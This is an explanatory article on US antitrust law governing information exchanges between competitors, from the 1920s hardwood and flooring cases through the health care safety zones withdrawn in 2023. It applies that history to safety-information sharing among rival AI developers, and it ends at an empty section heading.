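# The 2023 withdrawal of US antitrust safe harbors for information sharing, and safety exchanges between rival AI developers

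## How US antitrust law treats information shared between competitors

US antitrust law protects competition between businesses. It forbids rivals from fixing prices together, and it also covers some arrangements in which they only share information. Two federal agencies enforce it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which handles these cases through its Antitrust Division. Starting in the 1990s, the agencies published a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which they would ordinarily not challenge an exchange of information. In 2023 they withdrew the guidance that contained it. They had written that guidance for health care, but its withdrawal also bears on whether rival AI developers may tell one another what went wrong with their models.

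The companies most concerned are frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell competing products and face similar hazards. One of them may discover that criminals have found a way around its safeguards, while the same method works on a rival's model without the rival's engineers knowing. A safety exchange is an arrangement for AI developers to share information about safety research, incidents, threats or evaluation results (from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

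Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law restricts safety cooperation between rival AI developers. Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official wanted enforcers to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking a panel whether existing law already accommodates such cooperation (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). That law is mostly about boxes, wallboard and salaries, so an analysis of AI has to start from those areas.

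### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". Because almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, courts since the *Standard Oil* decision of 1911 have read the section to forbid only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore prove that at least two firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Section 1 does not apply to a firm that reads a rival's price in an advertisement and decides alone to match it, because the firm has made no agreement.

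Firms that share information usually meet the first requirement, an agreement, without realizing it. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), a case about makers of cardboard boxes. When a box maker asked a competitor for the latest price it had charged or quoted to a customer, the competitor usually answered, expecting the same in return. No firm promised to charge a particular price, and each could stop answering at any time. The Court held that this mutual expectation was enough to form an agreement. Two AI developers that regularly trade incident reports would probably have an agreement in this sense too, so most cases would depend on the second requirement, the effect on competition.

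Courts judge that effect by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of their effects. Price fixing is the standard example, and dividing markets between competitors is another. Defendants cannot escape liability by showing that the price they fixed was fair. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Container*, wrote that a per se rule is justified when a practice's likely harm, plus the cost of sorting harmless instances from harmful ones, far outweighs its possible benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

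The legal test for an information exchange depends on the violation the plaintiff alleges. Suppose three firms send each other their price lists every Friday, and their prices then rise together. A plaintiff may argue that the firms secretly agreed on the increase, and offer the lists as circumstantial evidence. If the court accepts this argument, the violation is the price agreement and the per se rule applies. The Department of Justice can also prosecute the agreement as a crime. Prosecutors need not prove any further act because, according to the department's *Antitrust Resource Manual*, "the agreement itself is what constitutes the offense".

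If the plaintiff has no proof that anyone agreed on prices, the remaining argument is that the Friday lists themselves dampened competition. The exchange is then the claimed violation, and the plaintiff has to win under the rule of reason. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, drew this line in *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), calling the two claims closely related but "analytically distinct". It also ruled out the shortened "quick look" inquiry that courts allow where the harm is obvious. Swapping information is not obviously harmful, so a court has to examine the market and the exchange in full.

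### Why shared information can hurt buyers

People generally buy and sell more sensibly when they know more, and Marshall accepted in his dissent that complete knowledge does no harm in a perfectly competitive market. Such knowledge becomes a problem when there are few sellers.

Take two sellers who have no agreement about price. While both charge a high price, each earns 10 a month. If one of them quietly undercuts the other, it wins customers and earns 16 a month until the other notices and cuts its price in reply. From then on the undercutter earns 4 a month. Over 12 months the choices work out as follows:

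- Keeping the high price earns 12 × 10 = 120.
- Undercutting earns (8 × 16) + (4 × 4) = 144 if the other seller takes 8 months to notice.
- Undercutting earns (1 × 16) + (11 × 4) = 60 if the other seller notices after 1 month.

Undercutting breaks even at 6 months, when it also earns 120. A seller who expects a price cut to go unnoticed for longer than that has a reason to make one, and buyers get a lower price. If the two sellers report their latest prices to each other every month, each learns of a cut almost at once, so neither has a reason to make one and buyers keep paying the high price. The rapid exchange of prices has the same effect as a promise not to undercut, even though the sellers have promised each other nothing about what they will charge.

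Outright cartels also need to exchange information, since each member is tempted to cheat on the others. *High Prices and Low-Level Conspirators*, a law review article, describes how they rely on middle managers and salespeople to exchange sales data and check that everyone is complying. There is also some evidence that exchanging information can limit price competition without a cartel agreement. Justice Abe Fortas, concurring in *Container*, pointed out that unusually sharp price cuts followed in some periods when box makers stopped exchanging prices. This evidence is only suggestive, because firms may also stop exchanging prices once a price war has begun.

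### What sharing is good for

A manufacturer that knows how much stock its industry holds can better match its output to demand. Buyers can also use shared figures if they get to see them. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a case about wallboard makers, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that information exchanges between competitors can make a market more efficient and even more competitive, and gave this as its reason for not applying the per se rule to them.

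The US government gave examples in a note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010). In one, a coalition of health care purchasers wanted to circulate comparisons of cost and efficiency at more than 300 California hospitals. The DOJ did not object because the data would be at least ten months old, no hospital's actual fees would appear, and the comparisons could help purchasers make better choices.

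In another of the examples, which concerns safety, a consortium of drug and biotechnology companies called Rx-360 planned to let its members share past quality and safety audits of their ingredient suppliers and split the cost of new ones. Without sharing, each company has to discover a careless supplier for itself, possibly after using the ingredients. FTC staff answered in September 2010 that they did not intend to recommend a challenge, because the plan called for no exchange of competitively significant information, had protections against misuse, and was expected to improve quality and safety. The case was fairly easy because a supplier audit reveals little about what a drug company will charge or launch next. An AI developer's report on a fault in its own unreleased model could reveal much more about the developer's plans.

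### What courts look at

In *Gypsum*, the Court emphasized two factors, the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Later courts and the agencies divided these into more specific factors. The table draws on *Gypsum*, *Todd* and the government's note to the OECD.

| Feature | Raises the risk | Lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Market structure | Few sellers with interchangeable products | Many sellers, or products that are hard to compare |
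| Type of information | Prices, wages, output, major costs, marketing strategy, new products | Information with little bearing on how firms compete |
| Age | Current or future | Past |
| Detail | Identifies a firm, customer or transaction | Averages across firms |
| Public availability | Only the participants see it | Buyers, workers or the public see it too |

The middle cell of the table's second row describes competitively sensitive information, meaning information that could help rivals coordinate. The worked example explains much of the rest of the table. Old figures reveal a price cut too late for rivals to respond quickly, and an average does not show which company made it.

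No fixed number of firms makes a market too concentrated. In *Container*, 18 box makers accounted for about 90% of shipments in the southeastern United States. Boxes made to the same specification were practically identical, and customers ordered only what they needed at the moment, so a lower price moved sales from one maker to another without increasing the total. But a newcomer could set up for $50,000 to $75,000, the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years, and prices were falling. The majority still found that the exchanges had stabilized prices, "though at a downward level". Three justices dissented for lack of proof, and even Fortas, who voted with the majority, called the evidence "not overwhelming". The decision is best read as showing how little it took in 1969 to condemn an exchange of current prices for identified customers. In the order that followed, *United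 States v. Container Corp. of America, et al* (M.D.N.C. 1970), the district court prohibited the firms from exchanging information about specific sales for the purpose or with the effect of stabilizing prices.

*Todd* was about wages instead of prices. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies with 80 to 90% of the industry's workforce had used salary surveys to hold down the pay of managers and professionals. A geologist's job differs from one company to another, which ought to make coordination harder, but according to the complaint, the companies had matched their jobs to benchmark positions at Chevron and agreed on percentage adjustments for the differences. The Second Circuit took this allegation seriously, and differences between products give less protection against coordination once competitors have a common way to compare them.

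The surveys did badly on nearly every row of the table. Some of the salary figures were current, and the companies discussed future salary budgets at meetings held at least three times a year. An outside consultant, Towers Perrin, combined the data, but a company could order subsets covering as few as three competitors. Using a third party therefore did not solve the problem, because the results were still detailed enough to check on a rival. Employees never saw the data, so they could not use it to bargain. The Supreme Court had been much more favorable in 1925 to averages that an industry published openly. In the survey case, the court revived a complaint that a lower court had dismissed. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the companies had broken the law.

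### Who can sue, and what a safe harbor is worth

The DOJ brought *Container* as a civil suit and *Gypsum* as a criminal prosecution, while *Todd* was a private class action. The FTC can also act, because a Sherman Act violation counts as a violation of the statute the FTC enforces. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private plaintiffs who prove an injury to their business or property recover three times their loss. The complaint in *Todd* alleged underpayment of $20 million a year at Exxon alone, so tripled damages would be $60 million for each year proved.

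Prosecutors must prove intent in a criminal antitrust case, whereas a civil case requires only an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect. The wallboard makers had telephoned one another to check the price a competitor was offering a particular customer, and they said they did so to comply with a price discrimination statute. The trial judge told the jury to presume that they intended whatever effect the calls had on prices. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that instruction and held that the government had to prove intent, though knowledge of the probable consequences can be enough when the harm to competition occurs. The Court feared that executives would avoid useful conduct close to the legal limit if an honest misjudgment could lead to a conviction. AI developers that shared information purely for safety would have a strong defense to a criminal charge, but they could still lose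 a civil suit if the exchange restrained competition and its benefits to competition did not outweigh the harm.

A safe harbor only partly answers the worry about caution, because it restrains only the agencies that issue it. In it, the agencies announce how they intend to use their own power to sue. The same is true of advice on a single plan, such as the FTC staff's answer to Rx-360 or a DOJ business review letter, in which the DOJ states whether it intends to challenge a specific arrangement. Even the issuing agencies are not fully bound. The health care safe harbor applied "absent extraordinary circumstances", and the FTC reserves the right to reconsider its advisory opinions.

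Judges may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it, and the safe harbors did not prevent private plaintiffs such as Todd from suing. They were still useful to a company's lawyers because they made a federal investigation or prosecution much less likely. The 2023 withdrawal changed the agencies' stated enforcement plans but left Section 1 as the courts had interpreted it. Congress would have to pass a statute exempting an exchange from the antitrust laws to protect it from every possible plaintiff.

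## 1921 to 1925: Brandeis defends shared trade statistics

The U.S. Supreme Court first ruled on information exchange between competitors in *American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921), which concerned an association of competing lumber companies that reported their sales, prices and output to one another. Six of the nine justices found the exchange illegal. Louis Brandeis, who had fought big business as a lawyer before he joined the Court in 1916, dissented. In 1925 he was in the majority when the Court accepted a more cautious version of the practice.

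### The Open Competition Plan

Two groups of hardwood producers merged in December 1918 to form the American Hardwood Manufacturers' Association. Of its 400 members, 365 took part in its Open Competition Plan. They ran 465 mills, about 5% of the country's hardwood mills, but produced a third of its hardwood.

Each member sent the association exact copies of its orders and invoices every day, with the buyers' names. Members also reported their production and stock and filed a price list every month, and they had to report any new price as soon as they set it. Inspectors checked how members graded their lumber so that firms could compare prices. The association could audit all the reports. A member that did not report received no reports, and one that failed to report for twelve days in six months was dropped from the Plan.

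The association gave members far more than averages. Every month, they received one another's output, stock and asking prices. By Saturday of each week, it also sent them a list of every sale up to the previous Tuesday, with the price and the buyer's name. News of a price cut therefore went out between 4 and 10 days after the sale. In the earlier example of two sellers, undercutting was profitable only if the rival took more than six months to notice.

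According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the association dealt in forecasts as well as the reports of past transactions that the producers' lawyers emphasized. It held 49 district meetings between January 1919 and February 1920, about one a week. Before each meeting, it sent members a questionnaire asking how much they expected to produce over the next two months, whether they planned to shut down, and what they thought of the market. F. R. Gadd, the association's "Manager of Statistics", compiled the answers. He also wrote market comments containing his own predictions and advice, which went to all members 19 times between February and December 1919.

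### Why the majority condemned it

Justice John Clarke, writing for the majority, accepted that nobody had proved a definite agreement on prices or production. He thought the Plan made one unnecessary, and called it "simply an expansion of the gentleman's agreement of former days". The members wanted to make money, the association kept urging them to act in "harmony", and the reports exposed any price cut at once. A firm that did not go along risked its reputation among people it met regularly, and perhaps retaliation by powerful rivals.

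Clarke took his evidence of purpose mostly from the association's own papers. At a meeting in Cincinnati in January 1919, the chairman warned that "no man is safe in increasing production". In May, Gadd sent out a sales report headed "Stop. Look and Listen", which predicted disaster from overproduction, and a week later a member at Shreveport called it "suicidal" to run a mill night and day. Clarke saw these as efforts to bring about an output restriction, in which competitors supply less than each would alone. Gadd was also open about prices, writing in April, "Values must increase, as our competition in hardwood is only among ourselves".

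That month Gadd also asked the members what the Plan had done for them. One answered that everyone with access to the reports brought their prices "to the top". Another had just sold a small order of oak at a price he considered satisfactory. He then learned from his first report that other mills were getting more, and raised his price by $6 per thousand feet. Over the year, prices rose by between 33.3% and 296% for varieties of oak, between 60% and 343% for gum, and between 55% and 181% for ash. Clarke conceded that prices in general were rising in 1919 and that wet weather might have held back production, but he concluded that the members' united action had contributed greatly to the increase.

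The producers compared their reports to the market news that newspapers and the government published for other commodities. Clarke answered that published news reached buyers as well as sellers and came without a "skilled interpreter" who kept recommending that sellers act together.

### Brandeis's dissent

Brandeis, joined by Justice Joseph McKenna, disagreed with the majority about what the Sherman Act forbids. "The essence of restraint is power", he wrote. In his view, friendly advice could be an unlawful restraint if the adviser had enough power to make it a command, and so could a combination that dominated its market or tried to. He saw no such power among the hardwood producers. They had not agreed on prices, output or territories, and nobody had coerced a producer, dealer or consumer. Each mill charged as much as it could get, and prices were never uniform.

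Brandeis was willing to assume that the Plan had raised average prices, but he argued that the illegality of a combination lay "not in its effect upon the price level, but in the coercion". This is the most radical step in the dissent and the furthest from the modern rule of reason, under which higher prices are a standard proof of harm.

Brandeis next relied on the Plan's openness, which would be unlikely in a cartel. Since the Plan's start in 1917, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had received a copy of every report and market letter. The district meetings were open to the public, and some dealers and consumers had joined the discussions.

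He also thought the Plan corrected an inequality. Most hardwood mills stood near the forests, far from the cities where dealers bought their lumber. The government published regular figures on the production and stocks of grain, cotton, coal and oil, and boards of trade published the prices, but nobody published either for hardwood. Dealers therefore knew more about the market than the mill owners who sold to them. The largest producers could pay for their own statistical bureaus, and pooling the figures gave the smallest participant the same knowledge.

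Brandeis regarded the warnings against overproduction as appeals to self-restraint, which Congress had not meant to prohibit. He also observed that the mills seemed to have ignored them. Some owners had bought tractors at great cost to haul logs out of rain-soaked forests. Mills with enough logs and equipment ran at night, and the industry was buying more new machinery than ever before.

Finally, Brandeis suggested that if the Court forbade such plans, the hardwood producers might merge instead. The Court had recently held that a single corporation could lawfully control half of the steel industry, and another practically all of the shoe machinery industry. The hardwood producers together made only a third of the country's hardwood. If they merged, the new company could set one price and one level of output for all its mills without consulting anybody. Brandeis offered no evidence that any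 of the producers were considering a merger, but his point about incentives does not depend on it, since the law as he described it was more lenient toward mergers than toward separate firms sharing statistics.

The argument fits what Brandeis had believed for years. Adelstein's *The Last Autonomist* describes his commitment to small scale and decentralized authority in both business and government. Phillips's *The Economics and Ideology of American Fair Trade* recounts that the American Fair Trade League, a prominent supporter of what its advocates called the "new competition", wanted looser antitrust laws so that firms could cooperate instead of consolidating. Brandeis was sympathetic to this kind of cooperation, but in *Other People's Money* he had accused the bankers at J. P. Morgan & Co. of using "cooperation" as a euphemism for financial concentration. Kirat and Marty note that, although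 he was known as a defender of pooled price information, he opposed the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1935 because it made industry-wide coordination binding on every company.

### What Holmes added

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with Brandeis but also wrote a short dissent. He wrote that he would have supposed the Sherman Act "did not set itself against knowledge". In his view, if lumber was cheap only because the mills did not know how scarce it was, the low price was temporary and did the community no good. Sellers who learned the facts and adjusted their prices were conforming to the market, and he could not see how that restrained it.

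Holmes also objected to the remedy. The order, as published by the U.S. Department of Justice, barred the defendants from compiling or distributing their stock, production and sales reports, and from discussing the prices that they or anyone else had charged or would charge for hardwood. Holmes found this surprising in a country with free speech. Even if the members had acted with a sinister purpose, he did not think it justified keeping "mills in the backwoods" ignorant while centralized purchasers took advantage of them. He was less careful about the purchasers, simply assuming that they were working as hard as sellers to learn the facts.

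### The dissent against the record

The dissent is weakest on the purpose of the meetings. Brandeis wrote that the government had introduced no evidence of a purpose to curtail production, which is hard to reconcile with the chairman's warning in Cincinnati or with Gadd's letters. Calling the advice "self-restraint" does not resolve the conflict. An adviser could have honest reasons to warn a mill owner against a night shift when the lumber yards are full, but by Gadd's own account they were not. He reported in April that production was about 60% of normal, and in May that it had reached only 65%. Between those reports, he warned against overproduction in a letter that also described stocks as below normal and demand as rising.

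Brandeis has the stronger argument about what the mills actually did. The producers' lawyers, whose arguments the U.S. Supreme Court printed with its decision, pointed out that some members ran at full capacity while others produced less than half of theirs. The monthly reports showed this to everybody, and the low producers did not protest. If the plan had really been restricting output, they would have been furious. Most meetings drew fewer than a third of the members, and on average fewer than half answered the questionnaires. The government replied that a reporting plan controls prices better than a secret price-fixing agreement does, because a member can cheat on the agreement but cannot hide a price cut from the reports. This is a good answer about prices, but it does not explain why members who were supposed to be restricting output bought so much machinery.

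The price rises are weaker evidence than Clarke thought. According to the producers' lawyers, the Department of Agriculture had studied the industry and attributed the rises to stocks run down during the war, pent-up demand, and heavy rain that reduced production. The lawyers added that prices had moved the same way for outsiders, who made two-thirds of the country's hardwood. That doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders would also have charged more if the members had pushed up the market price. But if the members had cut their output by 10%, the national supply would have fallen by only about 3%, which is unlikely by itself to have tripled prices. The Plan probably caused some of the increase and the shortage much more of it, but the opinions contain no comparison that would separate the two effects.

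Better price data would not have ended the disagreement. One member had been selling oak below the market because he did not know what other mills charged, and he added $6 to his price after seeing the report. Holmes thought the report had corrected a mistake, while Clarke treated it as evidence of a combination to raise prices. Both accounts fit the facts, and choosing between them requires deciding whether the law protects a buyer's chance to benefit from a seller's ignorance of the market.

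Clarke and Brandeis also disagreed about how open the Plan was. Clarke wrote that the reports went only to sellers and that the meetings were "nominally" open, while Brandeis insisted that the members kept nothing secret from any buyer. Copies did go to government offices and, according to the producers' lawyers, to several statistical publications. But Clarke seems closer to the truth, because a buyer bargaining over an order needed the figures as promptly as the seller had them, and a copy in a government file was little use for that.

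Brandeis's description of "a multitude of small rivals" is about half right. The average member produced less than a tenth of 1% of the country's hardwood, so no one firm could have moved the market. But if 5% of the mills made about a third of the hardwood, the average mill in the Plan produced roughly eight to ten times as much as the average mill outside it. Most of the smallest producers never took part.

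### From linseed oil to maple flooring

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Linseed Oil Company et al* (1923) shows where Brandeis's tolerance stopped. The case concerned twelve large firms that crushed flaxseed for its oil. They telegraphed the prices they quoted to a private bureau and promised to keep the results confidential. Each firm deposited between $1,000 and $10,000 in bonds, which it could lose by breaking the rules, and faced a $25 fine for missing a meeting. When a paint manufacturer said that it had bought ten barrels of oil for less than $1.46, one of the crushers had the bureau ask all the others whether they were responsible. Eleven denied it, and the twelfth had sold the company five barrels at $1.50. Buyers therefore had little chance of using one crusher's offer to get a lower price from another.

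The Court condemned the arrangement without a dissent, and Ballotpedia's *United States v. American Linseed Oil Company et al. (1923)* lists Brandeis and Holmes in the majority. Neither wrote an opinion, and they may have accepted the 1921 decision as precedent. But the arrangement would have failed Brandeis's own standard, because the information was secret and firms could lose money for disobedience. The imbalance of knowledge was also reversed, since a few powerful sellers were dealing with scattered, unorganized customers.

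In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court finally upheld a plan for sharing trade statistics. The defendants were 22 companies that made about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring, so their industry was far more concentrated than hardwood lumber. Their earlier associations had adopted a scheme allotting each member a share of total shipments, and later a minimum price equal to average cost plus 10%, with penalties for selling below it.

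By the time of the suit, the association circulated its members' average costs, but no minimum price. It also distributed a booklet of freight rates from Cadillac, Michigan, to several thousand destinations. The U.S. government (1924) argued that the "average costs" were really agreed minimum prices. Firms could use the averages and the booklet to quote identical prices without discussing them. For example, if the average cost of a given quantity of flooring is $80, freight to a customer is $12, and every firm adds the old 10% markup to the cost, then every firm quotes $80 + $8 + $12 = $100.

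Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, writing for the majority, agreed that firms could use the figures this way but found no evidence that these firms had. Their prices were not shown to be uniform and were usually lower than those of outsiders. Stone also thought that circulating such information did not necessarily restrain competition if there was no agreement. A manufacturer who hears of a surplus and decides to produce less is still making a free choice. In his view, restraint begins when competitors use the information to act in concert.

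The main differences between the three plans were these:

| | Hardwood, 1921 | Linseed oil, 1923 | Maple flooring, 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 365 firms | 12 firms | 22 firms |
| Information | Individual sales, price lists, forecasts | Current quotations and sales | Average costs, past sales, stocks |
| Buyers named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who received it | Members, with copies to the government | Participants only | Members, the government and readers of trade journals |
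| Pressure on members | Loss of reports, expulsion, advice on output and prices | Fines and forfeited deposits | None found |
| Decision | Illegal, 6 to 3 | Illegal, 9 to 0 | Legal, 6 to 3 |

The journals that printed the flooring statistics reached 90 to 95% of the people who bought from the members. This was much stronger evidence of openness than the hardwood producers had offered. Some of the other safeguards were recent. Until July 1923, four months after the government sued, the sales figures carried numbers identifying the mills that reported them. The members stopped discussing prices at meetings only after the linseed decision, and several witnesses admitted that future prices still came up in conversation outside the meetings. Stone suggested that the firms had been trying to stay within the law as the courts defined it. Justice James McReynolds, who had written the linseed opinion,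 dissented because he thought they kept looking for ways to evade it. Chief Justice William Howard Taft and Justice Edward Sanford also dissented, because they thought the evidence brought the plan within the two earlier decisions.

Brandeis and Holmes joined the majority, according to Ballotpedia's *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States (1925)*. Still, Stone did not make the 1921 dissent law, since he neither adopted the coercion test nor gave small firms special consideration. He left *American Column* standing and explained it as a case about a concerted effort to cut production and raise prices. His ruling covered only associations that shared costs, output, stocks and past prices "openly and fairly" and did not try to agree on how to act on that information.

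### The features Brandeis relied on

Brandeis's own standard was looser than the flooring decision in one respect and more demanding in others. He did not require old or averaged data, since he thought it served the public to distribute trade facts "however detailed", and he accepted forecasts and advice as well. What mattered to him was who took part, what power they had, and who else could see the results. He did not say that every one of these features was essential, but his defense of the hardwood producers drew on all six:

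- Each firm sets its own prices and output, with no agreement about either.
- Neither the association nor any participant can compel the others to follow its advice.
- Buyers, the public and the government can see what the participants see.
- The participants are many and independent, and together they neither hold nor seek a dominant position.
- The exchange supplies knowledge that larger rivals or trading partners already have and that smaller firms cannot get elsewhere.
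- Forbidding the exchange would give the participants a reason to merge.

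## 1993 to 2022: the safety zone for surveys among competitors

After *Maple Flooring*, trade associations could circulate average costs and past prices, but it was unclear how old the prices had to be or how many firms had to contribute to an average. In the 1990s the agencies set numerical thresholds for both, though only for health care.

### Why the agencies wrote the health care statements

Attorney General Janet Reno announced six antitrust policy statements for the health care industry on September 15, 1993, alongside First Lady Hillary Clinton and the chairman of the FTC. The administration was trying to reform health care and lower its cost. In remarks published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Reno said that health care providers had been asking what the antitrust laws allowed. Anne Bingaman, who ran the Antitrust Division, said that many had put off cost-cutting arrangements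 because they were unsure, according to the department's *Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements Issued for Health Care Industry* (1993).

In five years the agencies had challenged only eight of well over 200 hospital mergers, and they had never challenged a joint venture to buy expensive medical equipment. But hospitals could not be sure that this would continue, so the agencies described a safety zone for each of several kinds of cooperation and promised to answer most questions about specific plans within 90 days. One zone covered hospitals that took part in surveys of prices or wages.

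A year later the agencies replaced the six statements with nine. The Department of Justice's *New Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements Issued for Health Care Industry* (1994) lists a survey statement that covers health care providers in general, not just hospitals as before. The revision of August 1996, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, changed only the two statements on networks of doctors and other providers and left the survey conditions as they were. Under the revision, if doctors combined their work closely enough to produce significant efficiencies, the agencies would judge their joint prices under the rule of reason, even if the doctors did not share financial risk.

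### The conditions

The safety zone applied to written surveys of prices for health care services, or of the wages, salaries and benefits of health care staff. The Department of Justice and FTC's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) gives a single purpose for all the conditions, which was to stop providers from using a survey to discuss or coordinate prices or costs. It does not assign a separate harm to each condition, but the harms are fairly easy to infer:

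| Condition | Harm it guards against |
|---|---|
| A third party, such as a consultant, trade association, university or government agency, manages the survey | Competitors discuss prices or wages directly, or see one another's raw figures |
| The data are more than three months old | Competitors notice a price cut or pay rise in time to respond quickly |
| At least five providers contribute to each statistic | A contributor subtracts its own figure and works out what one or two others charge |
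| No provider's data make up more than 25% of a statistic, by weight | The "average" mostly follows one large provider |
| Recipients cannot identify any provider's prices or pay | Competitors identify a provider in some other way, even though the survey meets the numerical conditions |

The last condition was necessary because survey results could meet the numerical conditions and still reveal what one hospital paid. Suppose a consultant reports that six hospitals pay nurses an average of $40 an hour, and that five of the six pay an average of $39. If each hospital counts equally, both averages satisfy the five-provider and 25% conditions. But the six wages add up to $240 and the five to $195, so the remaining hospital must pay $45.

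The three-month delay alone would have done little to prevent collusion. In the earlier two-seller example, a seller who undercut the other and was found out after three months would earn (3 × 16) + (9 × 4) = 84 over the year, compared with 120 for keeping the high price. Combining the figures was probably the more important protection, since it hid which firm had changed its price.

The agencies did not require providers to show the survey to buyers or workers, although openness had mattered a great deal to both Brandeis and the *Maple Flooring* majority. Hospitals could keep a wage survey from their nurses and still qualify. A separate statement let providers jointly tell an insurer or other purchaser what they currently charged, as long as any figures the providers themselves could see were more than three months old and met the other survey conditions.

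### A wage survey before and after a merger

Suppose five separately owned hospitals in a city employ 1,000 nurses. Hospital A has 240 of them, B has 220, C has 200, D has 180 and E has 160. A consultant collects the nurses' January wages in writing and in May publishes a single average, weighted by the number of nurses. The survey is inside the safety zone because the wages are more than three months old, there are five contributors, and the largest has 24% of the weight in the average. Hospital A can subtract its own wages, but it learns only a combined figure for its four competitors.

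Then D and E merge, and the consultant repeats the survey in the same way. It now has four contributors, and the merged hospital accounts for 34% of the average, so the survey fails two of the conditions. A can also learn more from the result. If A removes its own wage from the average, the remaining figure covers 760 nurses, 340 of them at the merged hospital. A raise of $2 an hour there would increase that figure by about 89 cents. Before the merger, the same raise at any one competitor would have increased it by at most 58 cents.

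Adding a hospital with 200 nurses would bring the number of contributors back to five, but the merged hospital would still account for 28% of the average. Adding two such hospitals would lower its share to 24%, and the survey would qualify again.

The four-hospital survey would not be illegal just because it was outside the safety zone. The Department of Justice and FTC knew that some people thought the zones marked the limits of lawful cooperation, and wrote, "This view is incorrect." They had based the zones on a few factors that were easy to check, so the zones covered only some of the arrangements the agencies were unlikely to challenge. For exchanges outside the survey zone, the agencies would generally ask whether any harm to competition outweighed the benefits. They warned that exchanges of future prices or wages were very likely to be anticompetitive.

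In a case about nurses' pay, the DOJ was willing to accept survey terms that differed from the safety zone's. In March 1994 it accused a group of Utah hospitals and two associations of exchanging wage information to hold down the pay of registered nurses in Salt Lake County. The defendants settled without a trial or an admission. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (1994) allowed the Utah Hospital Association to publish surveys of nurses' current pay if at least ten separately owned facilities contributed to each statistic. With only five to nine contributors, the association had to leave out any pay practice adopted in the past three months. The 25% cap applied in both cases, and Utah hospitals could not see the raw data in either. A survey of current wages would have been outside the safety zone even with ten hospitals, but the DOJ was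 willing to allow one by an association it had just sued.

### Information other than prices

The 1996 statements had a separate safety zone for medical data that competing providers jointly gave to purchasers. A medical society could collect its members' results from a procedure and send them to an insurer that was deciding whether to cover the procedure. Providers could also develop suggested standards for treating patients. The agencies saw little risk to competition in either activity and thought both might improve care. They did not require the data to be a minimum age or to come from a minimum number of providers.

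The providers could discuss the scientific merit of their data with the purchaser, but they could not threaten to boycott an insurer that rejected their recommendations. The agencies also wrote that providers would violate antitrust law if they collectively refused to supply X-rays to a purchaser that wanted them before covering a treatment.

This zone covered information given to purchasers. The agencies did not create a similar zone for competitors exchanging technical or safety information only among themselves, which is closer to what AI developers do in a safety exchange. Such an exchange was not necessarily risky, but the parties had to rely on the general law or ask the agencies for advice.

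### Safety zones based on market share

In April 2000 the agencies issued guidelines for joint research, production, marketing and other cooperation in any industry. The FTC called them the first joint guidelines to address a broad range of agreements among competitors. The health care statements remained in effect.

The FTC and Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) contains a general safety zone based on market share. The agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration if it and its participants together had no more than 20% of each market it might affect. For example, if two companies each have 6% of a market and their joint venture has another 3%, the total is 15% and they qualify. If a third company with 6% joined the venture, the total would be 21% and they would not qualify.

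The zone had three exceptions. The first was for agreements that were illegal per se, so small firms still could not fix prices. The second was for agreements whose likely harm was clear enough for the agencies to challenge them without a detailed market analysis. The third was for collaborations that the agencies treated as mergers, usually because they ended all competition between the participants in a market for a long time. The agencies' example was two oil companies that combined their refining and marketing for twelve years.

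An exchange could qualify for one safety zone but not the other. All the hospitals in a city could join a properly designed wage survey, even though their combined market share would be far over the 2000 zone's 20% limit. A group of firms with 15% of a market could be inside the 2000 zone even if their information was too recent or too detailed for the survey zone, as long as none of the exceptions applied.

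The agencies added a safety zone for joint research, which applied only when at least three other independent research efforts had the specialized assets and the incentive to pursue a close substitute. If five companies could develop a certain kind of product, two of them could work together inside the zone, but not three.

The agencies regarded most joint research as good for competition. They also thought companies would find it relatively hard to collude over research, because much of it is secret, which makes cheating hard to detect. Their main worry was that partners might use a joint project to slow research down. They considered this more likely when the partners already had market power over an existing product and a new one would take away its profits. They suggested that participants might keep marketing staff out of the collaboration to guard against the spread of competitively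 sensitive information.

The FTC and Department of Justice used market share again in their *Statement of Antitrust Enforcement Policy Regarding Accountable Care Organizations* (2011). These organizations are groups of doctors, hospitals and other providers that coordinate the care of Medicare patients and can keep part of any savings. The basic limit was a combined 30% share of each service that two or more independent participants provided in the same local area, with an exception for rural providers. Hospitals also had to remain free to deal with insurers outside the organization.

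A low share did not allow participants to exchange prices for services they still competed to sell. The agencies told every organization to set up firewalls or other safeguards against this, and referred readers to the 1996 statements for guidance on information sharing. They said they might challenge an organization inside the safety zone in "extraordinary circumstances", and gave improper exchanges of price information as an example.

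### From health care to other industries

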